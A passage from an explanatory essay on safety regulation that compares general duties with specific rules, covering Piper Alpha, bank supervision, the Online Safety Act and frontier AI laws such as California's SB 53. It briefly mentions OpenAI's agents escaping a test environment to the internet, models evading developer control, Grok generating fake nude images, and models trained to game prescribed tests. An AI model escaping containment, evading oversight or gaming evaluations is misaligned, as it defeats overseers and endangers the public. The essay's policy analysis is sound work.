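More recently, the improvement has stalled. HSE's *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25* (2025) describes the rate of fatal injury as broadly flat over the past decade or so, excluding the pandemic years. The fatal injury figures leave out most deaths from disease. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by past exposure to asbestos, killed 2,146 people in 2024 (HSE, 2026), 17 times as many as workplace accidents killed the following year.

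HSE's comparison with other countries supports its view that Britain is one of the safest places in the world to work. This makes it hard to argue that a general duty must protect workers poorly, but it is much weaker evidence that the duty made British workplaces safe.

### Piper Alpha

The offshore oil industry is a better test, because Britain tried three approaches there in thirty years. At first, oil companies' licences required them to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow an industry code that had no legal force. In December 1965 the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank, killing 13 people. The inquiry recommended binding rules but warned that generalising about such a large and complex industry could be "both inapt and dangerous".

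Parliament passed a law for the purpose in 1971, but officials did not finish the regulations until 1980. Paterson points out that the last regulations covered the control of wells, and that several of the largest North Sea fields were already producing when they appeared. In 1977 the government extended the general duty in the 1974 Act to offshore employers but left the detailed rules in place. The Department of Energy enforced both and also licensed oil production.

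On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started equipment that an earlier shift had not finished servicing. The platform's permit system was supposed to prevent this, but the two shifts had not communicated properly. Gas escaped and exploded. The explosion disabled the fire-fighting system, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the shared pipelines, which fed the fire. The manager in charge gave no order to abandon the accommodation block, where many of the men were waiting. The disaster killed 167 people.

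The permit system had already failed in 1987, when a worker died. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, confirmed to Parliament that the operator, Occidental, had been prosecuted and fined over the death (Hansard (1990)). The punishment did not make the company fix the cause of the next accident.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found that Occidental had a superficial attitude to major risks and that government inspections were too superficial to show whether the platform was safe. He thought detailed rules encouraged companies to concentrate on compliance instead of looking for the dangers of their own platforms. He also thought such rules dealt badly with accidents in which several parts of a system interact. For example, an inspector can confirm that a platform has the required fire pump and permit form even if nobody has asked what happens if the first explosion destroys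 the pump.

However, Piper Alpha doesn't show that specific limits were the problem, because a general duty also applied to the platform and had not helped. Occidental had also failed to follow its own procedures. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, told Parliament that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Few sets of rules, general or specific, would work well with so little inspection.

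One of the first reforms was quite specific. In 1989, before Cullen had reported, the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. Everybody now understood the danger of a burning platform connected to a full pipeline, so there was little reason to let each company decide for itself how to deal with it.

### The safety case

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The most important was that each operator should have to submit a safety case, a document arguing that its installation was safe in both design and operation. HSE took over as regulator. Under regulations made in 1992, the operator had to demonstrate that:

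- its management system was adequate to ensure that it obeyed safety law;
- it had adequate arrangements for auditing that system and reporting the results;
- it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it had evaluated the risks and was reducing them to the lowest level reasonably practicable.

New installations could not start work until HSE had accepted their safety cases. For existing installations, it was illegal to operate without an accepted case after November 30, 1995. An operator that failed to follow the procedures in its safety case could be prosecuted.

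The duty is as general as before, but HSE now makes a decision before the dangerous work begins. It does not have to wait for an accident or prove that a platform is unsafe. The operator has to persuade HSE that the platform is safe, and loses money every day until it does. Once HSE accepts the safety case, the commitments in it become enforceable requirements specific to that platform. The commitments in a frontier developer's safety framework can become enforceable in the same way if the law requires the company to follow them, but a regulator that cannot reject the framework lacks the more important part of HSE's power.

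By the end of March 1995, HSE had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before it would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. Operators installed new equipment, looked for hazards more thoroughly and improved the fire protection of escape routes, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

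The same evaluation looked at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across the 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE cautioned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, since other laws, commercial pressures and the shock of the disaster had also led companies to make changes.

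These figures should also be treated with caution because they are calculated risks from documents that the operators wrote to persuade HSE, and because some of the improvements had not yet happened. Like the nuclear assessments, they are probably better at showing where the danger was than at predicting how many people would die. It is plausible that three of the oldest platforms were the most dangerous and that fixing them mattered most, but the 70% figure is much less certain.

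The regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Most managers still supported the idea, and some said it had helped them spend safety money where it did most good. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But more than a fifth wrongly believed that HSE wrote the cases, which suggests that a document meant to make a platform's own staff think about safety had not reached all of them.

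### Critics of the safety case

Managers complained about paperwork and having to hire consultants for the risk calculations. Their most common fear was that detailed rules would return through the approved codes attached to new regulations. Charles Woolfson made nearly the opposite complaint in Times Higher Education, arguing that the industry dismissed any regulation with specific targets as "old-fashioned" and used the language of goal-setting to keep its own discretion. They could both be right, since a company benefits from flexibility when it has a better method than the code and also when it wants to spend less.

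HSE itself provided stronger evidence against the system. After inspecting about 100 installations, it reported in 2007 that maintenance quality varied widely, even between platforms belonging to the same company. Operators struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for attention. Pipes and valves were deteriorating, although the main structures were in reasonable condition. HSE also found that engineers were losing influence within the companies and that senior managers did not adequately understand the danger of operating with worn safety equipment.

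Each of these installations needed an accepted safety case to operate. Cullen wanted the case to be a "living document" that changed with the platform, and operators at first had to resubmit it every three years. HSE found that each round achieved less than the last, and in 2005 it switched to a thorough review every five years. The maintenance findings suggest that a good argument for safety can go out of date while the document remains valid.

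After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, the American law professor Rena Steinzor raised the more serious possibility that BP's experience of safety cases in the North Sea had contributed to its attitude to risk. Paterson disagrees, and asks what critics would use instead of safety cases. Paterson argues that regulators could not write detailed rules for all of the industry's equipment, because the industry knows far more about it than they do. A regulator can more realistically look for what each company has overlooked. This is persuasive, but only if the regulator has enough expert staff to do that. HSE found the maintenance problems through inspections, not by rereading the safety cases.

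### Supervising banks before 2008

British bank regulation had a similar philosophy but much less success. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks partly through eleven broad principles. One required a firm to "take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively". In the years before the financial crisis the FSA promoted what it called "more principles-based regulation". Sceptics called this "light touch", according to Tattersall's *Supervision*.

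In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. By the end of 2008, the government had rescued some of the country's largest banks. The FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, published his account of what had gone wrong in March 2009.

The FSA's *The Turner Review* rejects the "light touch" label as a caricature because the FSA had always had clear rules. But it describes an underlying belief that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers are better placed than a regulator to judge its risks. FSA staff therefore checked whether a bank had proper systems and procedures. They seldom challenged the business itself, even when it depended on short-term borrowing that could disappear within a week. When a bank appointed someone to a key risk management job, the FSA checked for past dishonesty and left the bank to judge the person's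 technical skill.

A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor by having well-organised processes, even if it was taking too much risk. HSE looks at management systems too, but an oil company also has to show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The FSA did not require a bank to show anything equivalent about its strategy.

The trade press read the review as a retreat from principles. Professional Adviser's *FSA signals move away from principles approach* reported that the FSA would move towards a "more rules-based approach". The review's own evidence is more mixed, as its comparison of the FSA with supervisors in three other countries found that style was "not clearly correlated" with success.

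| Country | Style of bank supervision | Effect of the crisis by March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | intensive, with detailed inspection | severe |
| Spain | intensive, more rule-based | milder |
| United Kingdom | less intensive | severe |
| Canada | less intensive | milder |

One American agency alone kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank the size of Citibank, and American banks still failed. Spain looked like a success in 2009, but its banks needed a European rescue in 2012, so the comparison now gives less support to intensive supervision. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and Turner thought particular measures, such as Canada's limit on how much a bank could borrow relative to its capital, might explain more than the general style of supervision.

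Detailed rules also contributed to the failure. The FSA and the banks assigned many of their most skilled people to implement Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. Turner concluded that this drew attention away from trading losses and from the danger that banks would run out of cash, which turned out to be central to the crisis.

The Turner Review's approach combined more supervisory judgement with stricter numerical requirements. The FSA hired 280 more staff and told supervisors to examine whether a bank's business was sustainable. The review also proposed higher capital requirements and a simple cap on total borrowing. The cap is a specific limit that does not depend on estimates of how risky a loan is, so it is useful when those estimates are all wrong in the same direction.

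### The Online Safety Act

Britain's most recent large experiment with general duties is the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023. It requires services such as social networks and search engines to assess the risk that people will use them for illegal purposes, and to take proportionate measures against that risk. Services that children are likely to use have further duties. Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out the details in codes of practice. It published the first codes on illegal content in December 2024, and companies had to comply from March 2025. The main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

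Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October 6, 2026, it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million. Only two of the providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. The figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee.

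Many of the fines were for failings that are easy to see from outside, such as running a pornography site without age checks or ignoring a demand for information. In February 2026 Ofcom fined one operator, 8579 LLC, £1.35 million, the largest penalty for missing age checks at the time (Antoniou (2026), *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*). On September 4 it fined another provider £700,000 for the same failing and £30,000 for not answering an information request (Ofcom (2026)). That provider did introduce age checks, so a fine can achieve its purpose even if the regulator has trouble collecting it.

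The unpaid fines have more to do with where the companies are based than with the use of general duties. Ofcom began with small, risky services, most of them based abroad with no British assets to seize. A precise rule would be just as hard to enforce against a company that a British court cannot reach. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it, but only while the site is still breaking its duties. A company that blocks British users or adds age checks can therefore leave its fine unpaid without risking such an order. Griffiths wants Parliament to change this. He expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

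Ofcom is investigating X after a scandal over its AI chatbot Grok producing fake nude images of real people. The investigation will test the duties on a much bigger company. Ofcom (2026) published an update in October.

Campaigners, including the Online Safety Act Network, complain instead that the codes have become a maximum rather than a minimum. The Act treats a company that takes the measures recommended in a code as having complied with the corresponding duty. Suppose a platform's own risk assessment finds that strangers are using a new feature to contact children, and the code contains no measure for that feature. The platform can leave the feature unchanged without risking a fine. This gives platforms less reason to assess risks thoroughly, since doing so may reveal problems that the law does not require them to fix.

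Breaking a workplace code counts against an employer, but the 1974 Act does not guarantee that following it is enough to meet the employer's duty. Parliament gave online companies more certainty because they have to design systems for millions of users and cannot easily wait for a court to decide what "proportionate" means. The drawback is that a company following the code has no duty to address anything the code omits until the regulator adds it. The permit shield in American water law involves the same trade-off.

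Ofcom can require more of companies by revising the codes. On November 16, 2026, it announced stronger requirements on child sexual abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). But revision takes time, and a company has little legal reason to act before the codes change.

### A proposal to enforce the Seoul commitments

Britain has no comparable law for frontier AI. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models with the developers' agreement, but it cannot force a company to cooperate or to fix the problems it finds.

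*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie, 2026) proposes turning the promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 into legal requirements enforced by a new regulator. The promises include testing models before release and telling governments how the company manages severe risks. Ritchie argues that asking a few developers once to make their models resistant to misuse is more efficient than asking thousands of businesses that use the models but cannot change them.

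One objection is that companies might stop sharing problems with AISI if a regulator could use the information against them. Ritchie takes this seriously and would keep the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they could tell each other. Ritchie also thinks the voluntary system already has a similar weakness, because a warning from AISI could later help someone sue a company for negligence.

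Another objection is that banning a dangerous model in Britain would not stop someone in another country from using it to create a pandemic. Ritchie partly agrees but replies that national rules would still help with more local harms, such as chatbots that have sexual conversations with children, and would give Britain more influence in international negotiations.

Companies set their own limits under the Seoul commitments. A regulator that enforced those commitments as written could punish a company for breaking its promises, but could not reject promises that were too weak. HSE has that power over oil platforms. Ritchie also wants models to meet minimum safety standards, which the regulator would have to set.

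## The 2024 proposal to begin with principles and move to rules

Regulators may not yet know enough to write good safety standards for frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments start with broad principles, which are general duties, watch closely how developers meet them, and later write rules that set specific limits. Three of its five authors also wrote the proposal to combine risk thresholds with capability thresholds.

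The idea has a forerunner in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper raises the concerns that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and that models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. It proposes that companies, academics and civil society develop safety standards together, which "over time" could become legally enforceable. It also cautions that acting too early could lock in bad requirements, and that a regulator without enough expertise might end up serving the industry.

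The 2024 proposal changes the order by putting a binding principle first. Under it, even voluntary technical standards stay fairly general until somebody knows what they should contain.

### What each approach is good at

Schuett and colleagues compare pure versions of the two approaches, though most real laws mix them.

| | Principle | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" | "Test every model for dangerous abilities before release, using this protocol" |
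| Legal certainty | lower, because the regulator may disagree with the company's reading | higher |
| Cost of checking | higher, because the regulator must judge each case | lower, because an inspector compares conduct with the text |
| Ageing | slow | fast, so somebody has to keep updating it |
| Likely way to comply badly | doing too little, or too much, depending on the company's appetite for risk | ticking boxes or exploiting loopholes |

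The 2024 proposal gives Volkswagen's diesel cars as an example of a company gaming a rule. The cars' software detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do well on a test that the law describes in detail.

Principles also leave room for a company to invent a better safeguard, whereas a company that must use a prescribed one gains little from improving on it. However, principles weaken accountability, because the regulator and the company can blame each other when a principle fails, while the people who wrote a rule are responsible for its failure.

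### How specific, and who decides

The 2024 proposal places each requirement separately on a scale from general to specific, so a single law does not have to use one approach throughout. The method has two parts.

In the first part, policymakers find the most specific wording that would make sense. They ask how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. If companies have reasons to cut corners, the government should either prescribe what they do or supervise them heavily.

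The second part is to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. The choice depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating, whose incentives fit the purpose, and whether the delegating body can still oversee the work. For example, a requirement that changes every few months does not belong in a statute, and a standards body dominated by industry is a poor choice for a requirement that industry would like to weaken. The developer has to work out whatever these bodies leave open.

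For most frontier AI risks, the answers to the first set of questions conflict. Ignorance about the risks and remedies favours principles, while developers' incentives favour either rules or heavy supervision. The proposal combines principles with heavy supervision, so it works only if the supervision is good.

### Three examples

Schuett and colleagues apply the method to nine safety practices that the British government listed before its 2023 AI summit. One is model evaluation, or testing for dangerous abilities. They would keep the requirements for it general at every level. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training.

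Suppose a rule required developers to ask a model 100 written questions about viruses and report the score. A model that scores badly might do much better once it can search the internet and run code, so a company could obey the rule and miss the danger. The best methods also differ between models, and a developer's staff usually know their own models best. The law might therefore require only "adequate" testing. A slightly more specific version could list the kinds of ability to test, require outside testers, and require developers to take the results into account when deciding whether to release a model.

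The security of model weights falls in the middle of the scale. Anyone who steals the weights can get around the developer's safeguards and use the model for a fraction of what it cost to train. Good protection depends on the details of each company's systems, and experts are unsure which AI-specific attacks would work. But regulators can draw on national security agencies' long experience, some of it classified, of defending secrets against foreign states, so the government may know more about this than the companies do.

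The 2024 proposal already favours rules for reporting to the government, because it is fairly clear what information officials need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. It also supports quite specific requirements for how companies receive reports of ordinary software flaws, because reward programmes for finding such flaws have established good practice, and for labelling AI-generated content, where existing standards can be adapted. Requirements on safety frameworks, misuse, training data and safety research would mostly stay general for now, though the proposal suggests that a statute on safety frameworks could be at least as detailed as the promises companies made in Seoul.

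### The recommended sequence

1. Legislators require developers to follow principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and add rules where they already know what to ask for.
2. Regulators and independent third parties oversee how developers comply. Regulators can demand information, investigate and order changes. They might require a safety case before each release, or station staff permanently in developers' offices. Outside auditors test models and check that companies have followed their own policies.
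3. Governments urgently build up the regulator's expertise until it can judge a safety case or a safety framework without outside help.
4. As good practices emerge and the regulator becomes more capable, more of the principles become rules.

Only companies developing frontier AI would face this regime. Most other AI systems pose smaller and better understood risks, so the proposal calls for lighter regulation of them.

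The principle is much like the British duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and a safety case before release would resemble the offshore regime after Piper Alpha. But Schuett and colleagues take no position on how to enforce the principles, including who would bear the burden of proof and whether a developer would need the regulator's acceptance before releasing a model. The British duties got much of their force from their rules on those two points.

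### Testing the seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, and accept that a regime with more rules might be better if any of them is wrong:

- (A) Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- (B) Many safety practices are still new.
- (C) Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- (D) Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
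- (E) Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- (F) Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
- (G) Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Assumption A still holds for the risks as a whole. The 2024 proposal could cite assessments that found no meaningful increase in biological risk from existing models. A year later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reported that OpenAI rated its o1 and o3 models a "medium" risk for biological and similar weapons. But regulators can understand a particular danger before they understand the risks as a whole. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, a regulator would not have needed a full theory of AI risk to require better-isolated test environments and an alarm when a model reaches the internet. The British government required shutdown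 valves on offshore pipelines for much the same reason.

The evidence on B is mixed. Schuett and colleagues named three companies with safety frameworks in 2024. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and the frameworks had influenced binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Requiring a company to have a framework is therefore no longer premature. The tests that these frameworks rely on are less mature. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls on a leading machine-learning conference to demand evidence that other researchers can reproduce. Tests were still being developed in October 2026, when Scale AI published a benchmark to help US agencies assess chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark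 through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

That benchmark also counts a little against C, since Scale does not train frontier models. A stronger counterexample is the idea of a safety framework, which the 2024 paper credits in its footnotes to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Developers have better access to their models and can pay researchers more. This makes them good at refining safeguards, but the most important ideas may still come from elsewhere.

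D is the easiest to support. In 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the public should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". Nearly three years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that safety claims still rested entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they had chosen. "Entirely" is slightly too strong, because British and American government bodies also test some models. Companies also accept some scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were among dozens that urged Congress to preserve the American testing body, though at the time it had no power to stop a release.

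The assumption that developers can handle uncertainty about what a principle requires seems safe for the largest ones, which can afford many lawyers. But they can also use those lawyers to contest what the principle means, so this ability is not purely an advantage for the public. The assumption is weaker for smaller companies that reach the frontier later.

### Public expertise in Britain and the United States

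Assumptions E and F are in tension. The less a regulator knows, the stronger the argument against letting it write detailed rules, but the harder it is for it to judge a company's safety case. The proposal expected regulators to already have some of the necessary expertise or to acquire it soon.

Britain comes closest to meeting that expectation. It gave its AI Security Institute £100 million in initial funding, far more than the American equivalent received. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but found that the institute moved "as quickly as a tech startup".

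The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. IFP, a think tank, put the center's operating budget at $15 million and judged this too little for its tasks. FedScoop reported that in July Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know what CAISI would need. The center's director had just resigned after three months, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as "tiny" and still without a permanent leader.

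CAISI has also become less open. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports in June of an order for CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. It has not stopped publishing entirely, since NIST, its parent agency, lists later work on a Chinese model released in August and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office by November, which raised concerns about CAISI's independence.

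Expertise is of little use if decision-makers ignore it. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved, and that the decision on Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle between people with influence over the president.

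Experience in older fields gives F some support. HSE could judge offshore safety cases without writing a rule for each platform, but it could also reject them, and engineers understood the pumps, valves and fire walls involved. The FSA had less success with banks. F is plausible for a well-staffed regulator with the power to say no. The United States had no such regulator for frontier AI in 2026.

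### What would trigger the rules

The proposal sets no date for moving to rules and no test of readiness. Rules should come "as best practices emerge and regulators build up capacity", but nobody has a duty to decide when that has happened. Developers also have considerable influence over the timing. If they invent most safety practices, they can choose what to publish, and a company that prefers a vague duty has little reason to help the regulator write precise rules.

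The wait could be long, since Congress took 24 years to move from general goals to specific limits for water pollution and 20 years for toxic air pollutants. Schuett and colleagues use the example of nuclear regulation, which moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards broader goals. They explain that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than industry because the military had developed the technology first.

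The proposal's method could supply a trigger for moving from principles to rules. A law could require the regulator to answer the first set of questions for each principle every two years and publish the answers. If most developers already used similar safeguards and independent experts agreed that they worked, the regulator would have to propose a rule or explain why not. A serious incident could bring the review forward. Some later proposals schedule revisions of a minimum standard in advance. A deadline works better when missing it hurts the industry, as it did under the 1990 air pollution law. Publication matters too, because outsiders cannot press for better rules if they don't know the current ones. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains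 hidden* in September.

Britain's experience shows that capacity alone does not lead to rules. Labour's manifesto promised regulation, but Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in January 2025 that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Later that year Ritchie and colleagues recommended a regulator, which Parliament has not created, to enforce three principles: keep risks to society tolerable, protect models from theft, and give regulators and users relevant information.

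If a country passes the principle but never builds the capacity, each developer will usually decide for itself what risk is "acceptable" until something goes wrong. A court may then have to decide what the word meant, much as it would in a negligence case.

A government that doubts it will ever pay for enough experts should therefore start with more rules than Schuett and colleagues recommend. An inspector can check whether a test environment is isolated or an incident report arrived on time, but judging whether a safety case is convincing takes people who understand the model nearly as well as its developer does. Early rules will be cruder, and they will become outdated if the regulator is too weak to update them, as OSHA's 1971 chemical limits have. The law should keep the general principle in force alongside the rules, so that a company cannot defend a known danger by pointing to an outdated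 rule.

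## California, New York and Illinois: from reasonable care to published safety frameworks

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have put a duty of care on frontier developers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much safety the framework requires. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

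### SB 1047 and reasonable care

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and it aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause such a harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and would also have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut the model down.

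Earlier drafts of the bill went further, requiring developers to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a critical harm. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, several of them suggested by Anthropic, that removed the agency and the threat of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". This shifted the test from the result to the developer's conduct, which courts have long experience of judging. Under the earlier standard, a developer that had done everything sensible could still have fallen short.

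The amendments also narrowed when the attorney general could seek penalties. The original bill allowed them for any violation, while the final bill allowed them only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous practice. Anthropic had argued that officials knew too little to judge safety measures in advance and should hold companies responsible for actual disasters. Limiting penalties brought the bill much closer to ordinary negligence, including its main weakness, that the largest losses exceed what a company can pay.

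For a first violation, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, 30%. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

The bill listed four things for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
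- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparable models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive. A developer could have pointed out that its competitors did no better, but a court could still have found the whole industry careless, as Judge Hand did with tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

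The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. After the amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Some wanted Congress to address the issue instead, and others feared that companies would stop publishing model weights if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls an unusual move over a state bill.

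Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that regulating models by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. That objection explains little about the law he signed in 2025, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The larger change was to liability. A Carnegie Endowment review of state bills (2025) found that legislators had moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

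### What SB 53 requires

Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the bill's text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later training, so a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is covered. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold now, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

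The law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

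A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

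An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not publish a required document, does not report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own framework.

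Some invented cases show where the line falls.

| The framework | What the company does | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| "We test models with strong hacking skills only in an isolated environment" | tests one with access to the internet | yes, a broken promise |
| "We test models with strong hacking skills only in an isolated environment" | tests one with access to the internet and tells the public it was isolated | yes, a broken promise and a false statement |
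| "We take appropriate precautions during testing" | tests one with access to the internet after deciding that monitoring is enough | probably not |
| Leaves out how the company sets capability thresholds | follows everything else in the document | yes, because the document omits a required subject |

The company in the third row may be taking the greatest risk of the four companies because it never commits to isolating its tests, yet it has the least legal exposure. SB 53 made only one of SB 1047's four considerations enforceable: whether the developer followed its own protocol. Nobody has to decide whether the protocol was good, how it compares with others, or how rigorous the research behind it was.

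SB 53 retains a limited role for reasonableness. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". The legislature declared in the preamble that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but did not make this an obligation. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence and use a weak safety framework as evidence of carelessness.

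The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section covers only large developers.

Enforcement also depends on someone discovering that a developer has broken its commitments. According to a summary in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, a draft of SB 53 required annual independent audits, but the final law does not. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weaker bill to industry lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's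 suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

Late amendments also narrowed SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. That statute may not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports that the framework is dangerously weak, because SB 53 does not make a weak framework illegal.

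### Rewriting the framework

Companies were writing these frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early ones and found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. All three also let the company revise its policy as it learned more.

Anthropic had promised to pause if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. This argument is serious and may be right, but it applies to almost any burdensome precaution that competitors have not adopted, and Anthropic could act on it without anyone else's agreement.

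SB 53 allows such a change. A large developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and no official reviews whether the justification is convincing. Suppose a framework promises to stop training any model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. If tests in May show that a model can do this and the company keeps training it, the company has broken its framework. If it had deleted the promise in April, it could keep training the model without a violation, provided it published the change and did not mislead the public about it.

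Developers need to be able to revise their frameworks because tests and safeguards go out of date quickly. But a company is most likely to want a looser limit just as it is about to reach the existing one. HSE can reject an offshore safety case, but California's officials cannot reject a framework, whether new or revised.

### New York and Illinois

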